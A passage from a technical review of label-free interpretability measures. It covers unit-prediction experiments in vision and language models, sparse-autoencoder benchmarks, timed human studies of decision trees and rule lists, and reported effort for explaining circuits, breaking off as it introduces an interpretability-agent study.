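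A measure can remain useful even when networks are trained to improve it. Weight-sparse training directly controls only the number of nonzero weights and activations, but circuits mostly had fewer nodes, and more of the individual weights had rules that worked on new text. Because training did not target either of these scores, their improvement is better evidence than sparsity itself that the networks are easier to understand. Keeping one test out of the development process altogether would provide even better evidence, since researchers who repeatedly choose the method with the smallest circuits are optimising for circuit size even if the training procedure is not.

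The same concern applies to study time. Among ordinary models, small circuits might correlate with short study times because both result from a simple solution to the task. Training for small circuits could then shrink them without making the solution simpler, and the correlation would disappear in the models researchers had tried to improve. Researchers who intend to train for a measure therefore need to test it with readers on models trained that way. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim suggest using the share of explainable weights as a training target, but a network could meet that target with thousands of weights that each have a simple rule but combine in a way nobody can follow.

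## Experiments that test whether people can predict single units

People never used Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's rules for individual weights, but other researchers have tested whether people can predict when a single unit responds. These experiments need no concept labels, and researchers can check computed measures against the human results.

### The forced-choice task

Judy Borowski and colleagues introduced the task in 2020 for networks that classify photographs. It has four steps:

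1. Run a large collection of photographs through the network and record how strongly each one activates the chosen unit.
2. Show the participant nine photographs that activate the unit very strongly and nine that activate it very weakly.
3. Add two new photographs, one from each extreme, and ask which of them fits the strong set.
4. Repeat with other participants and other photographs. The unit's score is the share of correct answers.

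Random guessing gives 50% accuracy. If the images that strongly activate the unit mostly show feathers, a participant can choose a parrot over a bus without naming what the images share. A unit that detects something nobody has a name for can therefore score well on this test, although it would score badly in Network Dissection.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used the task to compare nine image classifiers. They ranged in size from GoogLeNet, a design from almost a decade earlier with 6.8 million parameters, to a model with 89 million. Some had trained on about a million images and others on 400 million. One reason to expect larger models to do better was that they have more units, and so less need for superposition.

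The researchers picked 84 units at random from each model and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 online workers gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the checks for attention and effort.

Participants answered correctly about 80% of the time, whichever model they saw. Most differences between models were not statistically significant, and two of the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored below GoogLeNet. The researchers designed the study to detect gaps of ten percentage points, so it could have missed smaller ones.

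The 80% figure overstates how easy the models are to understand, because the two new photographs came from the extremes of the whole collection. When the researchers repeated the test on two of the models with photographs from the 99th percentile of activation, accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not reliably easy at these lower percentiles. Participants had learned what activates a unit most, which told them much less about its ordinary behaviour.

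Using the same data, the researchers found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people predicted it. A unit that responds to only a few images might be easier to read, since whatever drives it should stand out. Whether the activation was concentrated in one part of the image also made no reliable difference.

Human scores for single units are noisy. If people get a unit right 80% of the time, a score based on 30 answers has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/30), or about 7 percentage points. But noise can't fully explain the missing relation, because a different computed score fits the same human data very well.

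### The Machine Interpretability Score

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000. In their later work on scoring units without humans, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model of how similar two images look that other researchers had fitted to human judgements. Call the strong and weak reference sets E⁺ and E⁻, and the two new photographs q⁺ and q⁻. The Machine Interpretability Score then works like this:

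1. Measure the similarity of each new photograph to every reference, and average within each set to get s(q, E⁺) and s(q, E⁻).
2. Calculate how much better each photograph fits the strong set: Δ(q) = s(q, E⁺) − s(q, E⁻).
3. Turn the gap between the two photographs into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)))).

4. Average p over 20 such questions about the same unit.

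Suppose q⁺ has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong set and 0.40 to the weak one, while q⁻ has 0.35 and 0.45. The two values of Δ are 0.20 and −0.10, which differ by 0.30. If α were 10, p would be 0.95. α controls how confident the simulated participant is. It is the only number the researchers fitted to the human scores, and they used 5% of the units to fit it.

Across units, the correlation between the computed and human scores was 0.80, close to the 0.82 or so that a perfect predictor could reach given the noise in the human scores. For averages over whole models, the correlation was 0.98.

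The researchers also predicted how accurately people would do on units that had not yet been tested. In GoogLeNet and another network, ResNet-50, they chose the 42 untested units with the highest scores (easy) and the 42 with the lowest (hard). The predicted accuracies averaged 99% for the easy units, and 63% and 59% for the hard ones. A new group of 236 people then took the forced-choice test, and their accuracy was close to the predictions, with a correlation of 0.85. Choosing units from the two extremes makes a high correlation easier to obtain. Still, the researchers had used the score to identify readable and unreadable units before anyone had looked at them.

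Without human participants, the researchers could score more than 70 million units in 835 models. Average scores per model ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, with GoogLeNet scoring highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have less predictable units, with a correlation between −0.5 and −0.6. Most of the difference between models came from their lowest-scoring units, and some models had a distinct group of units that scored barely above chance.

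Units in wider layers were somewhat more predictable, as one would expect if having more units reduces superposition, although width may correlate with other properties such as depth. In a first comparison on vision models, sparse autoencoders did not consistently improve on a layer's original units.

One experiment followed a single ResNet-50 through training. Its units scored above chance before training began. Their average score rose to about 0.93 after one pass through the data, then declined while the network's accuracy kept improving. Choosing a network by this score alone would therefore mean stopping training after the first pass, when the network was still less accurate than it later became. The researchers suspect that the network first learns simple detectors, for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with complex ones.

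### Scores from a unit's top images alone

Two related measures leave out the weakly activating images and use only the similarity among the images that activate a unit most. The index in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* is the average similarity between a unit's top five images. It measures similarity with LPIPS, which matched human choices less well than DreamSim did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, LPIPS's agreement with people peaked at 0.71, in the early layers. This comparison tested whether LPIPS picked the same photographs as people, which is not quite the same as testing whether the index ranks units correctly.

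The index was higher for directions found by clustering a layer's activations than for single neurons, which also suggests that readability depends on the choice of basis. But untrained networks showed a similar gap, so the images or the architecture must account for some of it.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, define a similar measure called clarity. They take the images that activate a unit most, usually 30, and where possible crop each one to the part that matters to the unit. A general-purpose image model then represents each crop as a list of numbers, **v**. Clarity is the average cosine similarity over all pairs:

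clarity = average of cos(**v**ᵢ, **v**ⱼ) for i ≠ j.

A unit can be clear by one of these standards and unclear by another. For example, a unit might respond to cats and to cars, with 15 examples of each, where images of the same kind have a similarity of 1 and images of different kinds have a similarity of 0. Each image matches 14 of the other 29, so the unit's clarity is only 0.48. But a participant in the forced-choice task would see both cats and cars among the references and could get every question right. Conversely, in a collection that contained only dogs, almost any unit would have high clarity, even if nobody could tell which dogs activate it.

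Dreyer and colleagues recruited more than 218 people to test the clarity measure and two others, one for how similar two units are and one for how far a unit mixes several meanings. The measures' correlations with human judgements were above 0.74. In one task, participants had to spot the odd one out among three concepts, and the computed measures often did better than the people. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that computation may be more reliable, and note that online workers have a reason to hurry. But doing better than people doesn't make a measure better at predicting how readers will do, since the measure may reflect patterns that people don't notice.

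They also found that training with a penalty on activations, which makes them sparser, improved all their computed measures. This is consistent with the earlier test, which found no relation between sparsity and human scores. That test compared units inside finished networks, whereas a penalty during training can change what the units detect. But they evaluated the sparser networks only with the computed measures, without new readers.

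The two families of score also give different results on the effect of training. A more extensively trained ResNet-50 had clearer units than the standard one, but the Machine Interpretability Score fell over most of a training run. The results may differ because Dreyer and colleagues looked only at the second-to-last layer.

### Features of language models

Text needs a different test, because nobody can take in eighteen passages at a glance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, test sparse-autoencoder features without written explanations, so a poor explanation cannot lower a feature's score. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell intuitively where it is active, whether or not its meaning can be put into a few words.

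The main test shows the reader five short excerpts, each 32 tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). Four of them activate the feature and one, the intruder, does not. Marks show which tokens activate the feature, and the intruder has marks on random tokens. The reader has to find the intruder, and guessing succeeds 20% of the time. The four genuine examples in each question come from the same tenth of the feature's range of activation strengths, so the test covers weak activations as well as strong ones.

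The features came from four layers of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose were the human readers. Their accuracy on 56 features averaged 65%, rising to 78% when the examples came from the strongest tenth. Accuracy was above 80% on a third of the features and below 30% on one in seven.

They then gave the same test to several language models. Example embedding, an alternative that takes less compute, uses a text-similarity model with 22 million parameters to check whether a new activating excerpt is closer to other activating excerpts than to non-activating ones. The Machine Interpretability Score makes a similar comparison for images.

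| Automatic evaluator | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0.84 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.83 |
| QwQ 32B | 0.78 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 |
| Example embedding | 0.48 |

Example embedding probably does badly because the small model's output depends on the passage as a whole and very little on which token is marked. The larger language models do well, and Claude mostly gave features lower scores than the human did. Paulo and Belrose find the lower scores reassuring because they suggest that Claude was not relying on complicated patterns that people would miss.

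The comparison includes little human data. Two people agreed closely, at 0.87, but they were compared on only 40 features, with three to five questions each. Claude's agreement was 0.86 with one of them and 0.69 with the other. People who had not designed the test might do worse.

In another experiment, all five excerpts activated the feature, and the intruder differed only in how strongly it did so. When four excerpts came from the strongest tenth of activations and the intruder came from the weakest tenth, Llama 3.1 70B identified the intruder 51% of the time. Many features are therefore not on-off detectors of one thing, and a reader who can tell only whether a feature is active misses part of its behaviour.

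The format of such a test can also give away the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) examines stored tests of written explanations in which every activating excerpt is a 17-token window centred on the strongest activation, so the peak always falls on the ninth token. In the non-activating excerpts, the marks are placed at random. A rule that uses only such cues might answer correctly without using the explanation. The intruder test may have a similar weakness, because randomly placed marks can look arbitrary even to someone who doesn't know what the feature detects. The same paper reports that van der Ben and colleagues (2026) found that the settings of the scoring procedure affected the results more than the design of the autoencoder did.

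### Features of a network that has learned nothing

A good score for a network's features should depend on what the network has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, checked this by training sparse autoencoders on trained and random versions of Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They used three kinds of random version. The first had the weights from before training began. The second had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones, and the third had such weights everywhere except in the layers that convert words to and from numbers. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word.

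For each autoencoder, a language model explained 100 features, and the score measured how well each explanation helped the language model recognise correctly marked tokens. The control scored close to chance. The random models scored far above chance, and at the largest model size their scores overlapped with the trained model's. The gap between trained and random models was wider at small sizes, consistent with earlier work on one-layer transformers, where the scores separated the two well.

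The random models' features are easy to predict because many respond to a single word. A random network still gives each word its own pattern of activations, and an autoencoder can pick that pattern out. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread grew from layer to layer, as expected if later features are more abstract, but in the random models it did not.

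The scores were accurate, since a feature that responds to one word is easy to predict whether the weights are trained or random. But a high average is not evidence that someone has begun to understand what a model learned. Heap and colleagues tested only scores that rely on written explanations, but single-word features should be easy in the intruder test too, and image networks also score above chance before training. Heap and colleagues recommend routine comparison with a random network. A reader could then subtract the random network's score, much as Barez and colleagues subtract the accuracy of people who have no explanation.

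### Sparsity and reconstruction in SAEBench

Developers of sparse autoencoders usually compare designs by two label-free measures, the average number of active features (fewer is better) and how well the autoencoder reproduces the model's activations. A common version of the second measure, called loss recovered, applies the faithfulness formula for circuits, using the language model's prediction loss as the score and the autoencoder's reconstruction in place of the circuit. If the loss is 3.0 with the original activations, 3.2 with the reconstruction and 8.0 with the activations set to zero, loss recovered is (3.2 − 8.0)/(3.0 − 8.0) = 0.96.

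*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how sparsity and reconstruction scores can mislead. An autoencoder with an unlimited dictionary could give every possible activation its own feature. It would reconstruct each activation perfectly with only one active feature, but its dictionary would list the model's activations without explaining them.

To find out how much this matters in practice, they trained more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs and scored them on eight measures. One design, Matryoshka, learns features at several levels of detail at once. It was slightly worse than the main alternatives at reconstructing activations with few features, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight measures, mainly those that test whether features match single concepts and keep different concepts apart.

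Feature absorption is one cause of the mismatch. An autoencoder can activate one fewer feature by having a specific feature also represent part of what a general one covers. A feature for words that start with S might then respond to 95% of those words and miss an arbitrary 5%, which other features have absorbed. Someone who saw only its strongest examples would confidently and wrongly predict that it responds to the other 5% too. Larger dictionaries made absorption worse in most designs and scattered concepts over more features, even though they improved reconstruction and made individual features easier to explain, as scored by a language model.

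SAEBench does not test label-free measures against human readers. Most of its other scores use concept labels, such as first letters or professions, and a language model judged interpretability. Autoencoders with fewer active features often scored better on interpretability. The ranking also depends on the model, since Matryoshka's advantage on one test disappeared in a smaller model. Karvonen and colleagues do show that an autoencoder can do better than others on sparsity and reconstruction but worse on the tasks people want autoencoders for.

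### From one unit to a whole network

People can predict when a unit responds without knowing how the network uses the response. Dreyer and colleagues found a neuron in a ResNet-50 that responds to palm trees. The network uses it to recognise oxen, apparently because many photographs of oxen have palm trees in the background. A participant in the forced-choice task could answer every question about the neuron correctly without ever guessing that it helps the network recognise oxen.

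If people or language models could predict features precisely, their predictions should be able to replace the real activations without breaking the model. Paulo and Belrose tried this in other work and report mostly negative results. Distinguishing an intruder from four other excerpts requires much less precision than this substitution does.

An average over units also doesn't reflect how many units there are. Two networks can both score 80% even if one has ten times as many units to study, and neither score covers the connections between units. Circuit size at least measures how many parts a reader would have to study.

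Accuracy also does not measure how long participants take to answer. A participant who recognises feathers at once scores the same as one who compares all eighteen references for a minute before choosing the same photograph. The 2023 data include a reaction time for every response, but the interpretability score does not use it.

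## Timed experiments with people reading small models

Researchers have timed people using models much simpler than image classifiers, such as decision trees, lists of rules and short formulas. These models fit on a page, so a person can run one by hand, and a researcher can vary one part of its structure at a time. The experiments below appeared between 2011 and 2019, before most of the work on circuits, and introduced the idea of checking a structural measure against the time people take.

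### Trees and tables

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions, such as whether an animal has feathers. Each answer leads to another question or to a leaf, which gives the model's output. *An empirical evaluation of the comprehensibility of decision table, tree and rule* (Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues, 2011) compared trees with written rules and with decision tables, which list combinations of conditions and the output for each. Business students who had never used these formats had to classify a case, check whether a model agreed with a statement, and decide whether two models were equivalent. They did best with tables in which exactly one entry applies to each case. All three formats can express the same model, so how easily people read a model depends on its layout as well as on what it computes.

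In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues looked for the properties of a tree that slow people down. Their trees had 3 to 11 leaves and sorted animals into classes such as birds and insects. The 69 participants were students, data-mining experts and other computer specialists, and 52 of them answered all 98 questions. Four of the tasks had right and wrong answers.

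| Task | Mean time | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Classify an animal | 17.8 s | 97.6% |
| Say which properties must change to put it in another class | 27.3 s | 87.7% |
| Check whether the tree agrees with a statement | 15.9 s | 96.0% |
| Find a property that is unusual for its class | 25.9 s | 72.8% |

The depth of the leaf a reader had to reach affected time the most. With the size and branching of the tree held fixed, a deeper leaf significantly slowed classification in 13 of 18 comparisons. Extra leaves slowed people less consistently, and hardly mattered when the answer was near the top of the tree.

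When people rated the difficulty of 11 whole trees, the average rating had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of leaves but only 0.57 with depth. The time to answer a question, by contrast, depends mostly on how much of the tree the question involves. The timing result is a point in favour of measures like circuit size, which count only the parts that one behaviour needs.

Names also mattered. Respondents compared pairs of trees on a scale from −3 to 3. On average, they favoured a tree with 4 leaves over one with 10 by 1.92 points, and a tree with meaningful names over the same tree with meaningless ones by 1.54. A measure of structure alone would give the same score to both versions of that tree. These are opinions rather than times, but they suggest that a label-free measure can miss an effect nearly as large as that of six extra leaves.

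### Lines, new concepts and repeated terms

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, ran six experiments with decision sets, which are lists of rules such as "if it is raining or the alien is tired, then fruit or grains" (an invented example). Participants used the rules to choose food or medicine for imaginary aliens, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. They predicted the model's recommendation, checked a suggested one, or said whether a change in the alien's situation would alter it. The researchers recruited 900 people online and analysed the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not pause for long.

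The table gives the number of seconds that each change added to the response time.

| Change to the rules | Food | Medicine |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| One more term in each result | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| One more new concept | 5.9 | 6.0 |
| One more repetition of the conditions | 0.9 | 1.9 |

New concepts slowed people significantly in both settings. Extra lines and terms did so in only one, and repetition did not slow people significantly in either. Going from one concept to five added about 24 seconds, while going from two lines to ten added 8 or 9. People took 9 to 21 seconds longer to judge the effect of a change than to predict a recommendation, so the task mattered about as much as the structure.

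A concept here is a combination of conditions that recurs in the rules. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules repeated the combination in full than when the rules defined it once and then referred to it by name. The researchers had expected the opposite. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (Narayanan, Chen and colleagues, 2018) had reported a similar gap of 12 to 15 seconds in earlier experiments.

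This result weakens the case for using description length to measure study time. Naming a repeated pattern can shorten a description, but here it made the description slower to use. One reason may be that every question came with new rules, so readers spent time learning a name they would never need again. Someone who studied one network for a week could reuse each name many times, which might save more time than learning the name took.

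### Counting operations

Leaves and lines can't be used to compare a tree with a formula. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, therefore counted operations, the elementary steps a program performs when it runs a model on one input. In a tree, each question takes three operations: looking up a value, checking whether this point is a leaf, and comparing the value with a threshold. Their two worked examples, 17 operations for a leaf at depth 5 and 32 at depth 10, fit the formula

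operations = 3 × depth + 2,

where the last two are presumably a look-up and a check at the leaf itself.

Suppose an input has the values a = 3, b = 4, c = 1, d = 6 and e = 2. An invented tree of depth 3 asks whether a is above 2 (yes), whether b is above 5 (no) and whether c is above 0 (yes), and then gives its answer. By the formula this takes 3 × 3 + 2 = 11 operations. An invented linear model with five features answers yes if

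2a − 2b + 3c + 0.5d − 2e + 1

is above 0. Here the sum is 6 − 8 + 3 + 3 − 4 + 1 = 1, so the answer is yes. Reaching it takes five multiplications, five additions or subtractions and one comparison, which is also 11 operations.

The tie comes from counting the two models differently. The tree's count includes eight look-ups and checks that a person hardly notices, and without them only three comparisons remain. The linear model's count leaves out look-ups, and adding one per feature raises it to 16. The linear models in the experiment were logistic regressions, which need four more calculations to turn the sum into a probability. The tree needs fewer operations on any consistent count, so people should follow it faster, based on the experiment's results. The count is a poor guide to how much faster, because comparing two whole numbers and multiplying two decimals each count as one operation.

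Slack and colleagues asked 1,000 people to run a decision tree, a logistic regression and a neural network with three neurons in each hidden layer. The researchers made the data simple enough for every type of model to classify perfectly, so differences in the models' accuracy could not explain differences in difficulty. After running each model, participants had to say what it would output if one input changed slightly. For the two models that needed arithmetic, they could still see their earlier calculations. The analysis covers the 930 people who passed a check on simple addition and said they had made a full effort.

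| Model | Ran it correctly | Right about the changed input | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 77% | 77% | 64% |
| Logistic regression | 64% | 62% | 46% |
| Neural network | 60% | 54% | 36% |

Guessing would give 50% in the first two columns and 25% in the last. Participants did no better than chance on the changed input to the neural network.

People took longer on models with more operations, most clearly when they ran a model for the first time. Some spent more than 30 minutes on a neural network. For trees, accuracy fell as the number of operations rose, but there was no clear trend within the other two types of model. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with models that take more than about 100 operations. But only the neural networks were that large, so the difficulty may have come from the type of model instead of the number of operations.

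The first two apartment-price experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, with 2,000 people in total, compared formulas that used two or eight features, but measured errors instead of time. The two-feature formula takes 4 multiplications and additions, and the eight-feature formula takes 16. People who saw all eight coefficients made the largest errors in predicting the formula's output, larger than people who saw no coefficients. That difference could not have been predicted from a count of operations, because hiding the coefficients doesn't change the calculation.

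### Speed, accuracy and practice

Response times are hard to interpret on their own because people can answer faster by taking less care. In pilot studies for the decision-set experiments, Lage and colleagues found that time limits made accuracy much worse because people tended to guess as time ran out. In the main experiments, they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. Complicated rules then slowed people down but did not significantly affect their accuracy. Under a deadline, the same rules might have caused errors instead of delays. If study time is defined as the time people need to reach a set standard of understanding, researchers don't have to decide how to weigh errors against speed.

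The results also depend on which people and which answers are included. Lage and colleagues dropped more than half of their recruits, mostly for failing the practice questions. This should not favour one set of rules over another, but the times come only from people who could already do the task. The response times also include only correct answers. If the people who were slowest on the hardest rules often answered incorrectly, the true effect of complexity on response time is larger than reported.

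People also get faster with practice, whatever model they are reading. Piltaver and colleagues made respondents answer a test question correctly before each task, and rotated the order so that every question came equally often at each position. This is sensible for comparing trees, but a researcher measuring study time wants to record some of the learning. In a pilot by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, people who could see the two-feature formula learned something about the model as well as the task. They began to guess prices close to its predictions before they had seen those predictions, probably because they had picked up that the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot.

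Asking readers how well they understand a model is a poor substitute for testing them. When Piltaver and colleagues asked people to identify unusual properties, students rated the questions about as difficult as experts did and took only about 3 seconds longer, but they got 36% of the answers wrong, compared with 11% for the experts. In the decision-set experiments, difficulty ratings rose with response times, while accuracy showed no clear pattern. Lage and colleagues note that online workers earn more per hour when they finish quickly, so the ratings may simply reflect a dislike of slow questions.

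People's stated confidence in a model can also differ from their behaviour. In the first apartment experiment, people who saw the simple formula reported a quarter of a point more confidence in its predictions, on a five-point scale, than people who saw the eight-feature version without coefficients. But their own price estimates did not follow the model more closely. A repeat of the experiment with lower prices found no significant difference in confidence.

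### Choosing a model by response time

Instead of looking for a structural measure that predicts response time, researchers can use response time itself to choose a model. Lage, Ross and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Interpretability Prior*, give each model the score

score = cap − mean response time,

where the response time is how long people take to predict the model's output, and any model slower than the cap scores zero. Timing people on hundreds of models would cost too much, so the method tests only a few:

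1. Train many models and keep those that are accurate enough. For the experiments with people, these were decision trees.
2. Time people on one of the models.
3. Use the times collected so far to estimate the response time of every untested model, on the assumption that models relying on similar features take similar times. Each estimate has a mean μ and an uncertainty σ.
4. Test the model with the lowest value of μ − σ next, and repeat.

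The last step allows the selection of models that people might read quickly but whose reading times are still uncertain. Suppose the estimate is 20 seconds with an uncertainty of 2 for one model, and 22 seconds with an uncertainty of 6 for another. Subtracting the uncertainty from the estimate (μ − σ) gives 18 and 16, so people read the second model next because its value is lower.

Lage and colleagues ran ten rounds with machine-learning researchers on each of two data sets. Nine people read trees that predicted whether mushrooms were poisonous, and seven read trees that predicted income from census data. Response times fell over the rounds on both data sets. The procedure was not given any structural measures, but it converged on a tree with the fewest nodes and shortest paths for the mushroom data, and on a tree that used the fewest features for the census data. No single structural measure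 therefore matched the readers' times on both data sets.

The evidence for this is weak. The differences in response time were not statistically significant, and with only one search per data set, the two results could differ by chance. Practice is less likely to explain the falling times. One person who took the same quiz ten times became only about 2 seconds faster, which is small compared with the differences between models.

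Simulations without people support the more general warning that proxies disagree. The researchers treated one structural measure as the true response time and used a second to search for good models. The best model by the first measure could rank far down the list produced by the second. Computing the first measure on a small sample of inputs often ranked models better than computing the second on all of them. Similarly, timing a few readers on a few questions may be more useful than counting edges exactly.

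Timed comparisons between models require comparable readers. In a pilot with online workers, 33 people took an average of 31.6 seconds to answer questions about a tree with medium-length paths, and 24 other people took 30.9 seconds with a long-path tree. Individual times varied so much that they could easily have hidden a real difference. Having the same people read every model reduced this noise, and is worth doing in any test of a label-free measure.

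### Running a model and discovering how it works

Readers in these experiments received a complete procedure, often with instructions for each calculation. Someone who studies a trained network has to find the relevant parts first and then work out what they represent. Readers took seconds or minutes to run the small models, whereas Gao and colleagues needed roughly a day to explain each of their circuits and spent most of it on work that the timed experiments leave out.

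People can also run a procedure without understanding it. In Slack and colleagues' data, 83% of the participants who ran the decision tree correctly also got the changed input right. Among those who ran the neural network correctly, only 61% did, although they had a full and correct calculation in front of them and guessing would have given 50%. Likewise, the specialists at ARC could have run AlgZoo's 432-weight model on one input with a calculator, but they could not explain most of its neurons.

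People can sometimes understand a model that is too large to run by hand. Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit has 283 edges, so running it by hand takes far more than the 100 operations at which people may start to fail. But a reader who knows that the circuit averages a signal over the preceding text can predict, without any arithmetic, that a very long list will cause an error. Slack and colleagues call a model locally interpretable only if people can run it by hand. That requirement makes sense in their example of a defence lawyer who has to check a client's risk score, but it is too strict for a circuit whose explanation lets people predict its behaviour without doing the calculation.

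A few of the timed tasks come closer than the others to testing how quickly people discover something in a model. Huysmans and colleagues asked students whether two models were equivalent, which required considering more than one path through each. Piltaver and colleagues asked respondents to find an unusual property, which required scanning the whole tree, and the number of leaves seemed to matter more in this task than in the others. If so, the time needed to follow a model and the time needed to discover something in it may have different best predictors. But this task had only eight questions about four trees, and the effect of extra leaves was not statistically significant. Respondents also knew what kind of fact they were looking for, which people who study an unfamiliar network often do not.

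## How long researchers and AI agents take to explain circuits

People who explain the circuits of trained networks rarely publish how long the work took. A few have given rough figures, which we can compare with the size of what they explained. More recently, researchers have assigned the same work to AI agents, whose steps a program can count.

### Working times that researchers have reported

The clearest figure comes from Gao and colleagues, who took roughly one researcher-day to explain each of three circuits by hand in their weight-sparse models. That time included removing leftover nodes and testing each description by changing activations. One circuit closes strings, another counts brackets, and the third tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string. In the third, one attention head copies the variable's name to where the code assigns it a value. Later, another head uses the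 name to find that place and copies the value's type to where the model uses it.

The parts of the string circuit have 41 connections in the whole model, compared with 100 for the variable circuit and 283 for the bracket circuit. The researchers report the same time for all three circuits but are not equally certain about them. They are "confident" about the string circuit and "reasonably confident" about the bracket circuit, and they offer a two-step outline of what they believe the variable circuit does. If they allowed about a day for each circuit, a harder one would get a less certain explanation instead of taking longer.

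Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, read a different kind of diagram. An *attribution graph* shows the steps that led a model from one prompt to one answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, made such graphs for the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. Train a replacement for the model's neurons, made of 30 million features that are rarely active and often stand for one concept.
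2. Run a prompt and calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the answer. Extra "error nodes" stand for whatever the replacement fails to reproduce.
3. Remove the features and connections that contribute little.
4. Read examples of text that activate each remaining feature, label it, and group features with related meanings.
5. Strengthen or weaken these groups in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

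Understanding one of these circuits takes "a few hours of human effort", according to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), even when the prompt has only tens of words. But Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. If every attempt took three hours (an invented figure), one satisfying explanation would take 12 hours of work on average.

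Some of those hours go into discarding wrong guesses. The researchers expected Claude to write the second line of a rhyming couplet word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end. The graph instead showed that features for candidate rhymes, such as "rabbit", were already active before the line began. Suppressing these features changed the word that ended the line.

Two older circuits are among the best known in the field. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and later heads copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) fully explained how small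 transformers use a Fourier transform to do modular addition.

A simpler network, with one layer of neurons and no attention, can learn the same kind of addition. The researchers who described its solution were surprised that finding it had taken so long, since many people had looked into the problem over the previous 18 months. They also noted that the trained network had no superposition, so it was hard to explain even without that obstacle.

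| Model | Behaviour | Size of what they explained | Effort | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse transformer | Closing a string | 12 nodes, 9 edges | About 1 researcher-day | Nearly perfect on the task |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Counting brackets | 7 nodes, 4 edges after simplification | About 1 researcher-day | Main steps, which predicted new errors |
| Weight-sparse transformer | Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | About 1 researcher-day | Two-step outline |
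| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Answering one short prompt | One pruned attribution graph | A few hours | A small fraction of the model's mechanisms |
| GPT-2 small | Naming the indirect object | 26 attention heads | Five authors, hours unknown | Passed its tests in part |
| Small transformers | Modular addition | The learned algorithm | Unknown | Full algorithm |
| One layer of neurons | Modular addition | The learned algorithm | Many people over 18 months | Full construction |

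### Why these records cannot test a measure

The sizes in the table have no common unit. One attention head in GPT-2 small contains about 197,000 weights, so 26 heads contain about 5 million, while the 9 edges of the string circuit are 9 weights. Counts also differ for the same circuit in the same model. An earlier workshop version of *Interpretability in the Wild* listed 28 heads instead of 26. A later study used a list of 18, which leaves out the backup heads that take over when others are ablated.

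The researchers also stopped at different points, so a few hours in one study can't be compared with a day in another. Gao and colleagues stopped when they had checked their descriptions of the nodes. Lindsey and colleagues stopped when they had learned something interesting from a graph. Wang and colleagues applied three numerical criteria, which their circuit met only in part.

The records consist mostly of successes, which can hide a real relation between a circuit's size and the time needed to explain it. Gao and colleagues chose circuits that looked simple, and Lindsey and colleagues call their examples a biased sample. Suppose small circuits take between 5 and 30 hours to explain and large ones between 20 and 200, but researchers give up after 40 hours. The published record would include every small circuit but only the large ones explained within 40 hours, so large circuits would seem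 to take only slightly longer to explain than small ones.

Explanation time also depends on the researcher's skill and tools. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their interface for reading graphs takes some time to master, so a newcomer's hours would differ from theirs. *Automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* describes a program that groups the features of an attribution graph by testing how they respond to prompts that vary one concept at a time. Researchers using it would spend less time on step 4 for the same circuit.

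### AI agents as repeatable readers

An AI agent built on a language model can run experiments on another model, read the results and decide what to try next. Measuring an agent's effort avoids several of the problems with measuring a person's. Researchers can give the agent the same instructions, tools and stopping rule for every circuit, and start it afresh each time so that it doesn't improve with practice as a person would. They can count its tool calls (requests to run an experiment), the tokens it reads and writes, and its wrong answers. The record also includes failed attempts. Running the agent several times on each circuit shows how much its results vary by chance.

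The number of tool calls measures effort only if the agent keeps working until it understands the circuit. An agent that stops early and gives a wrong answer uses few tool calls, which makes the circuit look easy. Researchers therefore have to hold the standard of success fixed when they compare tool calls, as with study times.

### Six published circuits

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (March 2026) tested an agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1. For each circuit, the researchers told the agent which attention heads and MLPs belonged to it, so the agent had to explain the parts but not find them. It studied one part at a time:

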